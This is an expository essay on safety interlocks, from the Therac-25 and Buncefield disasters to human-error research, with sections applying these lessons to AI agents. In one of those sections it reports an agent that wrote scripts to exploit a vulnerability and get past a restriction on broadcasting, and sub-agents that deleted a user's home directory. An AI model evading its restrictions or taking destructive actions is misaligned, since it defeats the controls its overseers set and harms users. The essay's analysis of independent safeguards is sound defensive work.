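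The hardware also masked the bug. The Chicago machine had blown fuses ever since the centre acquired it, but this looked like an electrical nuisance. AECL reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the protective circuits, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reuse. As Leveson and Turner point out, safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, so a good record in one machine does not show that the software will be safe in another. Before removing an interlock, a manufacturer needs to know how often it has tripped and why.

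### Learning to press "proceed"

The Therac-25 stopped often. It suspended treatment after a serious fault, and the operator had to reset it completely. If the fault was supposedly minor, the machine only paused, and the operator could resume by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

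An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, as people often do when warnings are frequent. Her training had also taught her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

The readings gave operators further reason to continue. In Hamilton, the display showed "no dose" after each shutdown, and the operator pressed "proceed" four times. In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped with "Malfunction 54", and the display showed that only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested had been delivered. She pressed "proceed", and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to find help. The intercom was broken that day, and the video monitor was unplugged.

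The ion chambers that measured the beam indicated a small dose when the real one was enormous, because the concentrated beam had saturated them. The operator was the last check on the machine, and the fault that caused the overdose had also corrupted the reading she relied on.

### The hardware that AECL added

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents with a physical workaround. It sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape the switch beneath it open, so that nobody could go back and edit. This blocked the editing sequence that had caused those accidents but did not address the counter. The US FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

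After the last accident, the American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The FDA concluded that correcting the known software errors would not be enough and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final plan, in July 1987, included these changes:

- A separate circuit would shut off the beam after one pulse of excessive radiation. The old shutdown needed three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds.
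- A sensor on the turntable would show its exact position independently of the original switches.
- Interlocks would prevent the beam from firing with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions, and would confirm that the target and filter were in place for X-rays.
- Any fault in measuring the dose would suspend treatment, and the operator would have to enter the whole prescription again.

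Some users had not waited for AECL to act. A clinic in Vancouver had fitted its own interlock, which AECL called redundant, to check the current from the electron gun.

Ed Miller of the FDA later wrote that he could not be certain that anyone had found every software error, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent another catastrophe. One of those features, the single-pulse circuit, responds to excessive radiation whatever the cause, so it could protect patients even from software errors that nobody had found.

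### When a software check is a real interlock

Software can serve as an interlock, and hardware fails too, so how a check relates to the thing it checks matters more than whether it is hardware or software. A similar idea in computer security is the reference monitor, a mechanism that allows or denies every request for access. The US government's control catalogue, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires it to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The Therac-25's turntable check was not always invoked, because the software skipped it on every 256th pass.

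An independent check has its own way to detect what is happening and its own way to stop the process. A second routine in the same program, reading the same variables, has neither. The check must also be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the system it guards, which is known as common-cause failure. The Therac-25's ion chambers were physically separate from the software, but the overdose itself made them misread.

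A check also has to be simple enough to verify. During AECL's later safety analysis, a consultant inspected the code controlling scanning and beam energy and found no faulty path. The code was so complex that the inspection gave little assurance, so AECL fitted computer-independent interlocks for both functions. A small design is easier to examine. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) describes an automated analysis of a model in which the operator chooses a mode, confirms it, fires the beam and finishes. The analysis found that pressing "enter" repeatedly was harmless but choosing the mode again was dangerous. The accidents were already famous, so the researchers knew which part of the machine to model.

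Even a check that meets all these conditions can enforce the wrong rule. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements (mistakes about what the software should do) rather than coding errors like the Therac-25's. An independent interlock would have stopped the Therac-25 because everyone agreed on where the turntable should be, but many decisions about an agent's work have no agreed answer.

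### Software limits on AI agents

Most AI agents act on files, accounts and databases, which have no moving part like the Therac-25's turntable for a physical interlock to lock. Since nearly all the limits on these agents are software, the useful distinction is whether a limit can fail along with the model.

A rule written in the agent's instructions belongs to the first group. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. Their instructions shared a limited context window with their work. When the window overflowed, the sub-agents lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

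*Parallax* (2026) proposes that the part of a system that reasons about actions should be unable to carry them out, with an independent validator between it and the part that can. The validator also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that a model's statement that it has finished should not count as proof. A validator that relied on the agent's account of its own actions could be misled, as the Tyler operator was by a saturated instrument.

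Agents also test limits more persistently than a hospital operator does, so a gap that a careful person might never find by accident is much less safe with an agent. The Therac-25's faults appeared only when someone happened to type at the wrong moment. Another developer in the practitioner study described an agent that was restricted from broadcasting messages. It spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got past the restriction.

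Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, apply similar reasoning at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source. They treat an agent as a fallible operator and want physical limits enforced by controls that do not depend on the model. One of their software interlocks uses a server that can run only one operation at a time, so the server rejects any attempt by an agent to move equipment during a scan.

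This interlock does not depend on the agent's judgement, but it covers only commands sent through that server. It cannot detect a person moving a motor by hand or a second program connecting to the equipment directly. Du and colleagues therefore recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, set to read-only except where a task needs more access. Changing the agent's code cannot remove that restriction, which still applies if the agent opens its own connection.

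## Buncefield: an interlock disabled by a missing padlock

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. The vapour exploded, and the fire burned for five days. Unlike the Therac-25, the tank had an independent interlock. This switch should have stopped the flow whatever the main gauge showed, but it failed because nobody had fitted a padlock to it.

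HSE and the Environment Agency jointly investigated the accident as the Competent Authority for the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. They could not publish the underlying causes until the criminal cases ended in 2010 with the conviction of five companies. Their report, *Buncefield*, came out in 2011.

### The night of the overflow

A pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold six million litres, at 18.50 on Saturday. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, relied on the same reading. At 03.05 the gauge stuck. The displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling, so none of the alarms could sound. The supervisors were used to waiting for an alarm before they acted.

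The independent high-level switch sat above all three alarm levels. It should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded its own alarm. It did neither, and by 05.37 petrol was spilling from vents in the tank roof. A white cloud of vapour spread through the still air until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by warned the staff, and at 06.01 someone pressed the fire alarm button. The button also started the firewater pump, which probably produced the spark that ignited the cloud.

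More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet so early on a Sunday.

### How a test could disable the switch

The petrol in Tank 912 lay under a floating lid. The switch was meant to work as follows:

1. The lid rises with the petrol until it lifts a weight hanging from the switch.
2. The weight lets a magnet rise.
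3. The magnet operates a reed switch, a small electrical contact that responds to magnetism.
4. The reed switch sets off the alarm and the emergency shutdown.

The device's maker, TAV Engineering, gave it an external lever so that technicians could test it without filling the tank to the brim. Raising the lever lifted the magnet just as the floating lid would have. After the test, the technician was supposed to return the lever to the horizontal and padlock it there.

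The lever could also drop below the horizontal. TAV sold the switch for detecting low levels as well as high ones, and technicians lowered the lever to test it in that role. On Tank 912 the lower position had no use, and it disabled the switch because the magnet could no longer reach the reed switch however high the petrol rose. Without the padlock, a technician might leave the lever down, or it might fall by itself.

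A technician could therefore raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a pass and leave the switch inoperative. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in July 2006, warned that such a switch "gives the appearance of functioning normally when tested". Other tank sites in Britain and abroad had the same type of switch, so HSE passed the warning to industry bodies in Europe, the United States and Canada.

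### Why nobody knew what the padlock was for

According to the COMAH Competent Authority, TAV had changed the design in a way that made the padlock more critical, but it did not tell suppliers or users. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch on 1 July 2004, apparently assumed the padlock was there to prevent tampering, as padlocks usually are, and left it off. The depot's staff did not know the padlock mattered either.

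The depot's safety report, which the regulations require, called for a formal review whenever staff replaced critical equipment. In such a review, staff would normally consider how the new part differs from the old one and whether the test procedure has to change. Nobody did this for the new switch. Auditors missed the omission because they checked that procedures existed but not that people used them. Fifteen years earlier, after the Piper Alpha disaster, Lord Cullen had asked for audits of actual practice.

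Staff had also grown used to operating tanks without a working high-level switch. They knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank for three months before the switch was replaced. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had operated without a high-level switch for at least nine months.

### Production pressure and poor handover

The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the tank returned from maintenance on 31 August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called in Motherwell, whose engineers never established why it stuck. Because each quick fix seemed to work, staff did not enter the failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. One supervisor asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauges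 were becoming unreliable.

The amount of fuel passing through the depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s. Much of the increase came after a neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. Storage space was short, and supervisors diverted deliveries between tanks to avoid overfills. They controlled only one of the three incoming pipelines and could not directly see the flow in the other two. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

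The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts without fixed breaks, and overtime sometimes brought their total to 84 hours in seven days. Managers had tried to recruit another supervisor, but the existing ones resisted because they would have lost overtime pay.

Supervisors spent about 15 unpaid minutes on the handover between shifts. The handover form covered only the pipeline that the depot controlled, and it recorded the position at the end of the shift instead of what had happened during it. There is evidence that the supervisors were confused on the night of the explosion about which pipeline was filling which tank. The screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

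The display had not changed for two and a half hours when the tank overflowed, so an alert supervisor might have noticed. Pressure on staff and poor handover help to explain why nobody did. They explain the missing padlock less well, because that error was made when the switch was bought and installed 17 months earlier. The trial judge said the prosecution had not presented cost cutting as a major feature of its case, and that the failings had more to do with slackness, inefficiency and complacency.

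### Layer-of-protection arithmetic

Engineers can estimate how much a safeguard such as the switch contributes by a method called layer-of-protection analysis. They start with an initiating event, something that would lead to the accident if nothing intervened, and estimate how often it happens. They then treat each safeguard as a layer with its own probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when it is needed. The calculation is a multiplication:

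accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails × …

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Buncefield. They assume that a tank would overfill once a year if nobody intervened, that operators miss one such event in ten, and that the switch fails one time in a hundred.

| Illustrative case | Events a year | Operator fails | Switch fails | Overflows a year |
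|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers work as assumed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The switch is dead | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The switch is dead, and the operator relies on the stuck gauge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tank overflows about once in a thousand years with both layers in place and about once in ten years with the switch not working, although the control room looks the same in both cases. The last row is closest to what happened at Buncefield, where the gauge that usually warned the supervisors had failed.

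Suppose staff leave the switch disabled 5% of the time, and it fails once in a hundred demands the rest of the time. Its overall probability of failure is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06, six times the figure in the table. A switch that is ten times more reliable would reduce this only to about 0.051, because most of the risk comes from staff failing to padlock the switch in its working position after a test.

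The industry groups these probabilities into safety integrity levels, or SILs. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the following bands for safeguards with no more than one demand a year.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 |

A switch that fails exactly once in a hundred demands is therefore at the top of SIL 1. However, an instrumented safeguard that does not meet the process industry's standard, BS EN 61511, can count for a tenfold reduction at most. This limit comes from *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), in which a group of regulators, companies and trade unions set out after Buncefield how fuel depots should do the analysis. In the example, the limit raises the calculated frequency from 0.001 to 0.01 a year.

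An overflow kills people only if the vapour builds up, ignites and reaches someone, so analysts also multiply by the chance of each. The guidance treats the risk of an explosion that could kill between two and ten people as broadly acceptable only if the explosion is expected less than once in a million years.

### When a safeguard counts as a separate layer

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* sets three conditions for counting a safeguard as a layer:

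- **It is effective.** It detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer. A high-level alarm is incomplete unless someone or something responds by stopping the flow.
- **It is independent.** It shares no failed part with the initiating event or with another layer. If the gauge has stuck, an alarm that uses the same gauge counts for nothing.
- **It is auditable.** People can test it and show that it still performs as it did when new.

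The independence condition applies to people too. If an accident begins because an operator forgot to stop filling the tank, the analyst may not be able to count the same operator's response to a later alarm as a separate safeguard. Tank 912 had three gauge alarms, a supervisor and a switch, but all except the switch depended on the gauge's reading. Once the gauge stuck, those four safeguards could help only if a supervisor happened to notice that the displayed level had stopped moving.

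Companies found these rules hard to apply. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven analyses that operators of fuel and chemical storage sites had sent to HSE. Some handled dependence between layers inconsistently, and most used some data that were unsuitable or very uncertain. Some analysts had split one human task into several steps and multiplied the error rates as if the steps were independent, which can make an accident look much rarer than it is. Human error dominated several of the estimates in every analysis, so the final figures may be much less precise than they appear.

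The usual way to allow for common-cause failure, where one cause defeats both layers, is the beta-factor model. It takes a component's failure rate, λ, and splits it in two:

- failures that affect one component alone: (1 − β) × λ
- failures that affect both components through a shared cause: β × λ

Take two level sensors, either of which can stop the filling, and suppose each fails on one demand in a hundred. If they were fully independent, both would fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Now suppose β is 15%. The shared part is 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015, and the chance of two separate failures adds about 0.00007. The total is roughly 0.0016, about 16 times the independent figure. The second sensor has made the system about six times safer than a single one, where simple multiplication promised a hundred. (The example assumes that the probability of failure splits in the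 same proportion as the failure rate.)

The 15% comes from operating experience. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended a β of 15% for process transmitters, the instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, up from the 6% assumed in a 2013 industry handbook. For shutdown valves, they raised it from 5% to 12%. Results differed widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment, so each figure is an average that may not suit a given plant. Still, the increases suggest that engineers had been too optimistic about duplicate equipment.

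At Buncefield, β for a second switch of the same type could have been close to 1. If Motherwell had supplied the back-up that the supervisor wanted, its staff would probably have left the padlock off that one too. A different kind of sensor from another supplier would have been more useful, particularly if someone else tested it.

### How often people defeat interlocks on purpose

Nobody deliberately disabled the switch on Tank 912, but people often disable interlocks on purpose. The most frequently cited figures come from a German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), which questioned about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines.

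*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006), by Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth of the project team, reports the experts' average estimate that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%, or 37% in total. The often-repeated "about a third" is therefore a fair summary, but it rests on the opinions of 940 inspectors and safety specialists about metalworking firms, and nobody counted the devices. An announcement hosted by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, turned this into "at least 37%" of all stationary industrial machines, which goes beyond the evidence.

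Respondents to a later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. This is lower than the earlier figure, but the later survey covered many more industries. In woodworking and metalworking, the closest match to the earlier sample, the figure was 39.6%. The 839 respondents were mostly safety professionals who had come across the survey at trade fairs, in journals or on social media, so the sample may not be representative. More than half believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous decade.

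The reasons are mostly practical. In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task that prompts people to defeat safeguards, and just over half named setting up and repair. During these jobs, workers often need to watch the moving machine up close, which a locked guard prevents. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines could perform certain operations only if someone defeated a safeguard. They also found that operators underestimated the danger, worked faster without the device and often faced no consequences. Most of the machines in the German cases were recent and carried the European CE safety mark, so the problem was not confined to old equipment.

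*The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015), from the accident insurers' research institute IFA, illustrates a common method, which is to defeat a door switch with a spare copy of the part that normally sits on the door. Manufacturers sometimes encourage the practice. About one in five respondents to the newer survey had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat a safeguard during installation or servicing, and some reported that machines had arrived with the spare part included. In a small British study of computer-controlled machine tools, HSE also found that managers and operators regarded defeating interlocks as the norm.

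Light barriers and similar devices detect a person without putting a door in the way. Only 14.9% of respondents to the German survey said that people often or permanently defeated them, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV attributes the lower figure to these devices being less of a hindrance, which fits NIOSH's advice that a good engineering control should not interfere with the work.

Managers' attitudes also seem to matter. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that someone had defeated a safeguard. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, against 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported a resulting accident, against 17.9%. These are correlations in a survey of opinions, so they cannot establish that tolerance causes the accidents. According to *Germany* (2022), a summary of the survey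 by the French body EUROGIP, defeated safeguards are thought to cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

### The procedures behind an interlock

An interlock can do its job unattended only while it is correctly installed, in working order and switched on. People have to follow procedures to keep it that way.

When the device is installed, someone who understands it has to tell the buyer which parts are essential, and the buyer has to confirm that they are present. Each test has to end with a check that the device is back in its working position. HSE asked depots to find out at once whether they had TAV switches, to fit the proper locking device and to make sure they held records of installation and tests. Depots that could not confirm that their switches worked were to use temporary measures, such as close supervision and measuring the fuel level by hand.

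Maintenance and fault-finding sometimes require bypassing an interlock, so bypassing needs its own procedure. Someone has to authorise the bypass, provide another safeguard while it lasts and make sure it ends, unlike on Piper Alpha, where the fire pumps stayed on manual most of the time. The same issue arises when a user changes a permission setting to switch off the checks on an AI agent's actions.

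Good design can remove the need for some of these procedures. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, so forgetting the padlock no longer disables the switch. The pin works regardless of what the technician knows, but someone still had to find and modify the older switches.

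## How time pressure, repetition and automation weaken human checks

The switch on Tank 912 worked only if a technician put its lever back correctly. Most other safeguards also depend at some point on a person who reads a form, an alarm or a request and decides whether the work may go on. An approval prompt for an AI agent is one such check. Psychologists and safety engineers have measured how often people get these checks wrong. Errors become more likely when people are short of time, real dangers are rare, warnings keep repeating, or a machine does most of the job.

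### Time pressure

Engineers began putting numbers on human error in the 1960s. According to Simon French of Manchester Business School, the early methods treated a person like any other component, with a probability of failing that analysts could trace through the rest of the system. A later method in this tradition is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J.C. Williams introduced in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a study for HSE, describe the steps:

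1. The assessor matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a nominal error probability. For restoring a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking, it is 0.003.
2. The assessor picks out the adverse conditions that apply, from a list of 38. Each has a maximum effect, the most by which it can multiply the error probability.
3. For each condition, the assessor judges what proportion of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1.
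4. The assessor multiplies everything together:

error probability = nominal probability × [(effect − 1) × proportion + 1] × (the same term for each further condition)

An effect of 1 means no change, so the formula scales only the part above 1. The bracket equals 1 when the proportion is 0, so the condition has no influence, and it equals the condition's full effect when the proportion is 1. If the product exceeds 1, the assessor treats the probability as 1.

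Suppose a technician has to return a safety switch to service after a test, and the nominal probability of error is 0.003. Shortage of time has a maximum effect of 11, and the assessor judges it to be 40% present. The multiplier is therefore (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability is 0.003 × 5 = 0.015. The technician now makes a mistake about once in 67 tests instead of once in 333. If colleagues also keep interrupting, distraction (maximum effect 4, judged half present) multiplies the error probability by another 2.5, to about 0.04.

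Williams later reviewed the multipliers with a colleague at HSE's laboratory. The table gives some of the values from *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016).

| Condition | Maximum effect on error probability |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the task | about 17 |
| Time pressure | about 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Time of day (worst at about 03:00, best at about 16:00) | 2.4 |
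| Boredom | about 1.4 |
| Loss of sleep | 1.2 for every 24 hours lost |

In this table, time pressure is far more harmful than tiredness or boredom. The operators who tried to restart the pump on Piper Alpha were under time pressure.

The multipliers are less exact than they look. Bell and Williams assessed some 25,000 papers and found only 180 with usable data on errors. They judged 32 of the 38 original conditions fit for purpose, including some on which they found no new evidence either way. They set each maximum by looking at how the results clustered and estimating the worst case. Williams's company paid for part of the work.

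HEART as a whole has done reasonably well in tests. Bell and Holroyd describe a 1997 study in which 30 practitioners each estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks. Only the researchers knew the true values. Ten practitioners used HEART and the others used two rival methods. Estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, and no method clearly beat the others.

Individual estimates are less dependable. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can reach very different answers for the same task, because so much depends on judgement. If a second assessor judged the technician's shortage of time to be 80% present, the result would be 0.027, nearly double the first. HEART also does not model dependence between errors, so it cannot show how much a second signature adds when the second person trusts the first. It is probably more useful for working out which condition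 to fix than for supplying a number for the kind of calculation fuel depots use.

### Rare dangers

Even checkers with unlimited time tend to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" gradually spend less time on each image, until they give up before they would normally have found the target.

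Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested whether people miss rare targets because they don't see them or because they press the wrong button out of habit. Twenty volunteers looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, misses rose from 10% when targets were common to 31% when they appeared in 2% of images. With it, the miss rates were 4% and 10%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Many of the misses were therefore slips that people noticed just after answering.

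A study of breast cancer screening suggests that the effect matters in radiology. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that it would matter much there, because a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and has time to notice a slip. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, cancers made up only about 1% of the cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

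The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the second, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues accept this limitation but point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have weakened the effect they found.

The problem may get worse as targets get rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a luggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 banned items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Researchers have since found the effect in searches for road hazards and skin lesions too, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

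Improving an automatic filter can make the human reviewer behind it less reliable, because people miss a larger share of dangerous requests when such requests are rare. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 requests, of which 500 are dangerous, and misses 7% of the dangerous ones, or 35. If a filter first removes 99% of the dangerous requests, the person sees only five among 505, or about 1%. If the person now misses 30% of those, one or two get through. The filter has made the whole arrangement about 23 times safer, but the gain would have been 100 times if the reviewer's miss rate had stayed at 7%. This example is hypothetical and uses miss rates from laboratory studies, but it shows that the two safeguards are not independent.

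### Repeated warnings

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might interact with another drug, exceed a safe dose or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

Doctors may have good reasons to override a warning. The patient may have taken the drug for years without trouble, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the risk. In studies where reviewers checked the reasons against guidelines and patients' records, the share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Overrides of allergy warnings were usually justified, while those of kidney-related warnings often were not. Five of the studies also looked at harm, and Poly and colleagues list all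 five as finding more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. Doctors who dismiss nearly every warning keep doing so despite some mistakes because they are right much of the time.

The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* defines as a gradual loss of responsiveness after repeated exposure. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested this explanation, distinguishing desensitisation, in which people stop noticing an alert as it becomes familiar, from overload, in which they receive more alerts than they can sort into useful and useless. The data covered 112 clinicians in New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

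The results favoured overload over desensitisation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts, which left too little variation to say much about them. Desensitisation remains an open question because an earlier study, cited by Ancker and colleagues, found that responses to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

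If the 30% figure reflects cause and effect, adding reminders beyond about three per visit would reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Relative to a visit with one reminder, the number accepted would be 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as high with two reminders and 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 times as high with three, but only 1.37 times as high with four and 1.2 times with five. The median in the study was 3.2. However, the study compared different clinicians and did not deliberately vary the number of reminders.

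Many hospitals have nurses scan a bar code on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and the computer warns them if the two do not match. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes, based on observations of nurses at work, staff interviews and a month of computer records.

Some nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes to door frames, carts and scanners, or wore them on their sleeves, so that they could scan without going to the bed. Others scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each one, or muted the alarm to avoid disturbing patients. Where a hospital required a second nurse to check high-risk drugs, that nurse sometimes confirmed without looking at them. The computer then recorded a check that had not taken place. Supervisors on Piper Alpha similarly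 signed permits without visiting the site.

Nurses overrode the bar-code system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded. In roughly three-quarters of those cases, their stated reason was that the code would not scan. Wristbands got wet or chewed, batteries died, carts did not fit through doors, and on some packets a label reminding staff to scan the bar code covered it. Koppel and colleagues blamed many of the workarounds on poor design and found none that were malicious.

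The scanners were still useful. In one year at four of the hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were about to do in response to 23,828 alerts, nearly four for every thousand scans. Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm, so their study cannot show how many errors the workarounds caused or whether the system prevented more errors than it let through.

### When a machine does most of the work

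Koppel and colleagues also found nurses who stopped reading drug labels because they expected the scanner to catch any error. Psychologists call this automation complacency, which means checking a machine less carefully than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the related tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for evidence. People then miss problems the machine does not flag, or follow its incorrect advice.

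*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) demonstrated complacency using a simple flight simulator, which volunteers operated for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers were supposed to notice and deal with themselves. For some volunteers, it caught the same proportion of faults throughout. For the others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

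After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automated system behaved consistently detected about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose system's behavior kept changing. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults with either kind of system. Complacency therefore looks like a decision, probably an unconscious one, to attend to other pressing work when a machine seems steady. The busy supervisors at Buncefield, who relied on an alarm to alert them, were in much the same position.

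A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. It found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not eliminate it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed the other form of automation bias, in which people follow a computer's wrong instruction. Some of the student volunteers did this even though gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted the instruction.

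Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why this problem is hard to solve through better design. Engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails. Research on vigilance had already shown that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. Manual skills also fade with disuse, so an operator who has to take over in an emergency may be out of practice when the work is hardest.

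Bainbridge also argues that if a computer has the job because it decides faster or weighs more information than a person can, a person cannot check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. More training does little to help, because the supervisor still lacks the time and information for a full check.

Less automation is not necessarily safer. According to a research summary in slides on a NASA site, more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails. The remedy proposed in the slides is transparency, because a system that shows what it is doing helps its operator keep track of the situation.

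### People as a source of safety

Studies of error count people's failures, so they can understate how much people contribute to safety. Checklists, which are purely procedural controls, have produced some impressive results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted a 19-item list. The checklist appears to have saved lives, as deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11% to 7%.

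By contrast, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths after the province pressed its hospitals to use surgical checklists. Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklists were introduced, so neither settles whether checklists reduce deaths. One plausible reason for the difference is that the first eight hospitals had volunteered and introduced the list with training and local support, while many in Ontario were complying with a requirement. Staff can tick every item on a checklist without having the conversation it is meant to prompt.

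Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who developed one of the human reliability methods that Bell and Holroyd reviewed, later made the more general objection that counting errors is misleading. If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, the 9,999 successes also need explaining. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he attributes them largely to people adjusting their work to conditions that no procedure covered. Because the same adjustments produce both success and failure, an employer that suppresses every departure from the rules may lose more safety than it gains. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* describes a similar shift in focus across the field, from individual mistakes to the whole system.

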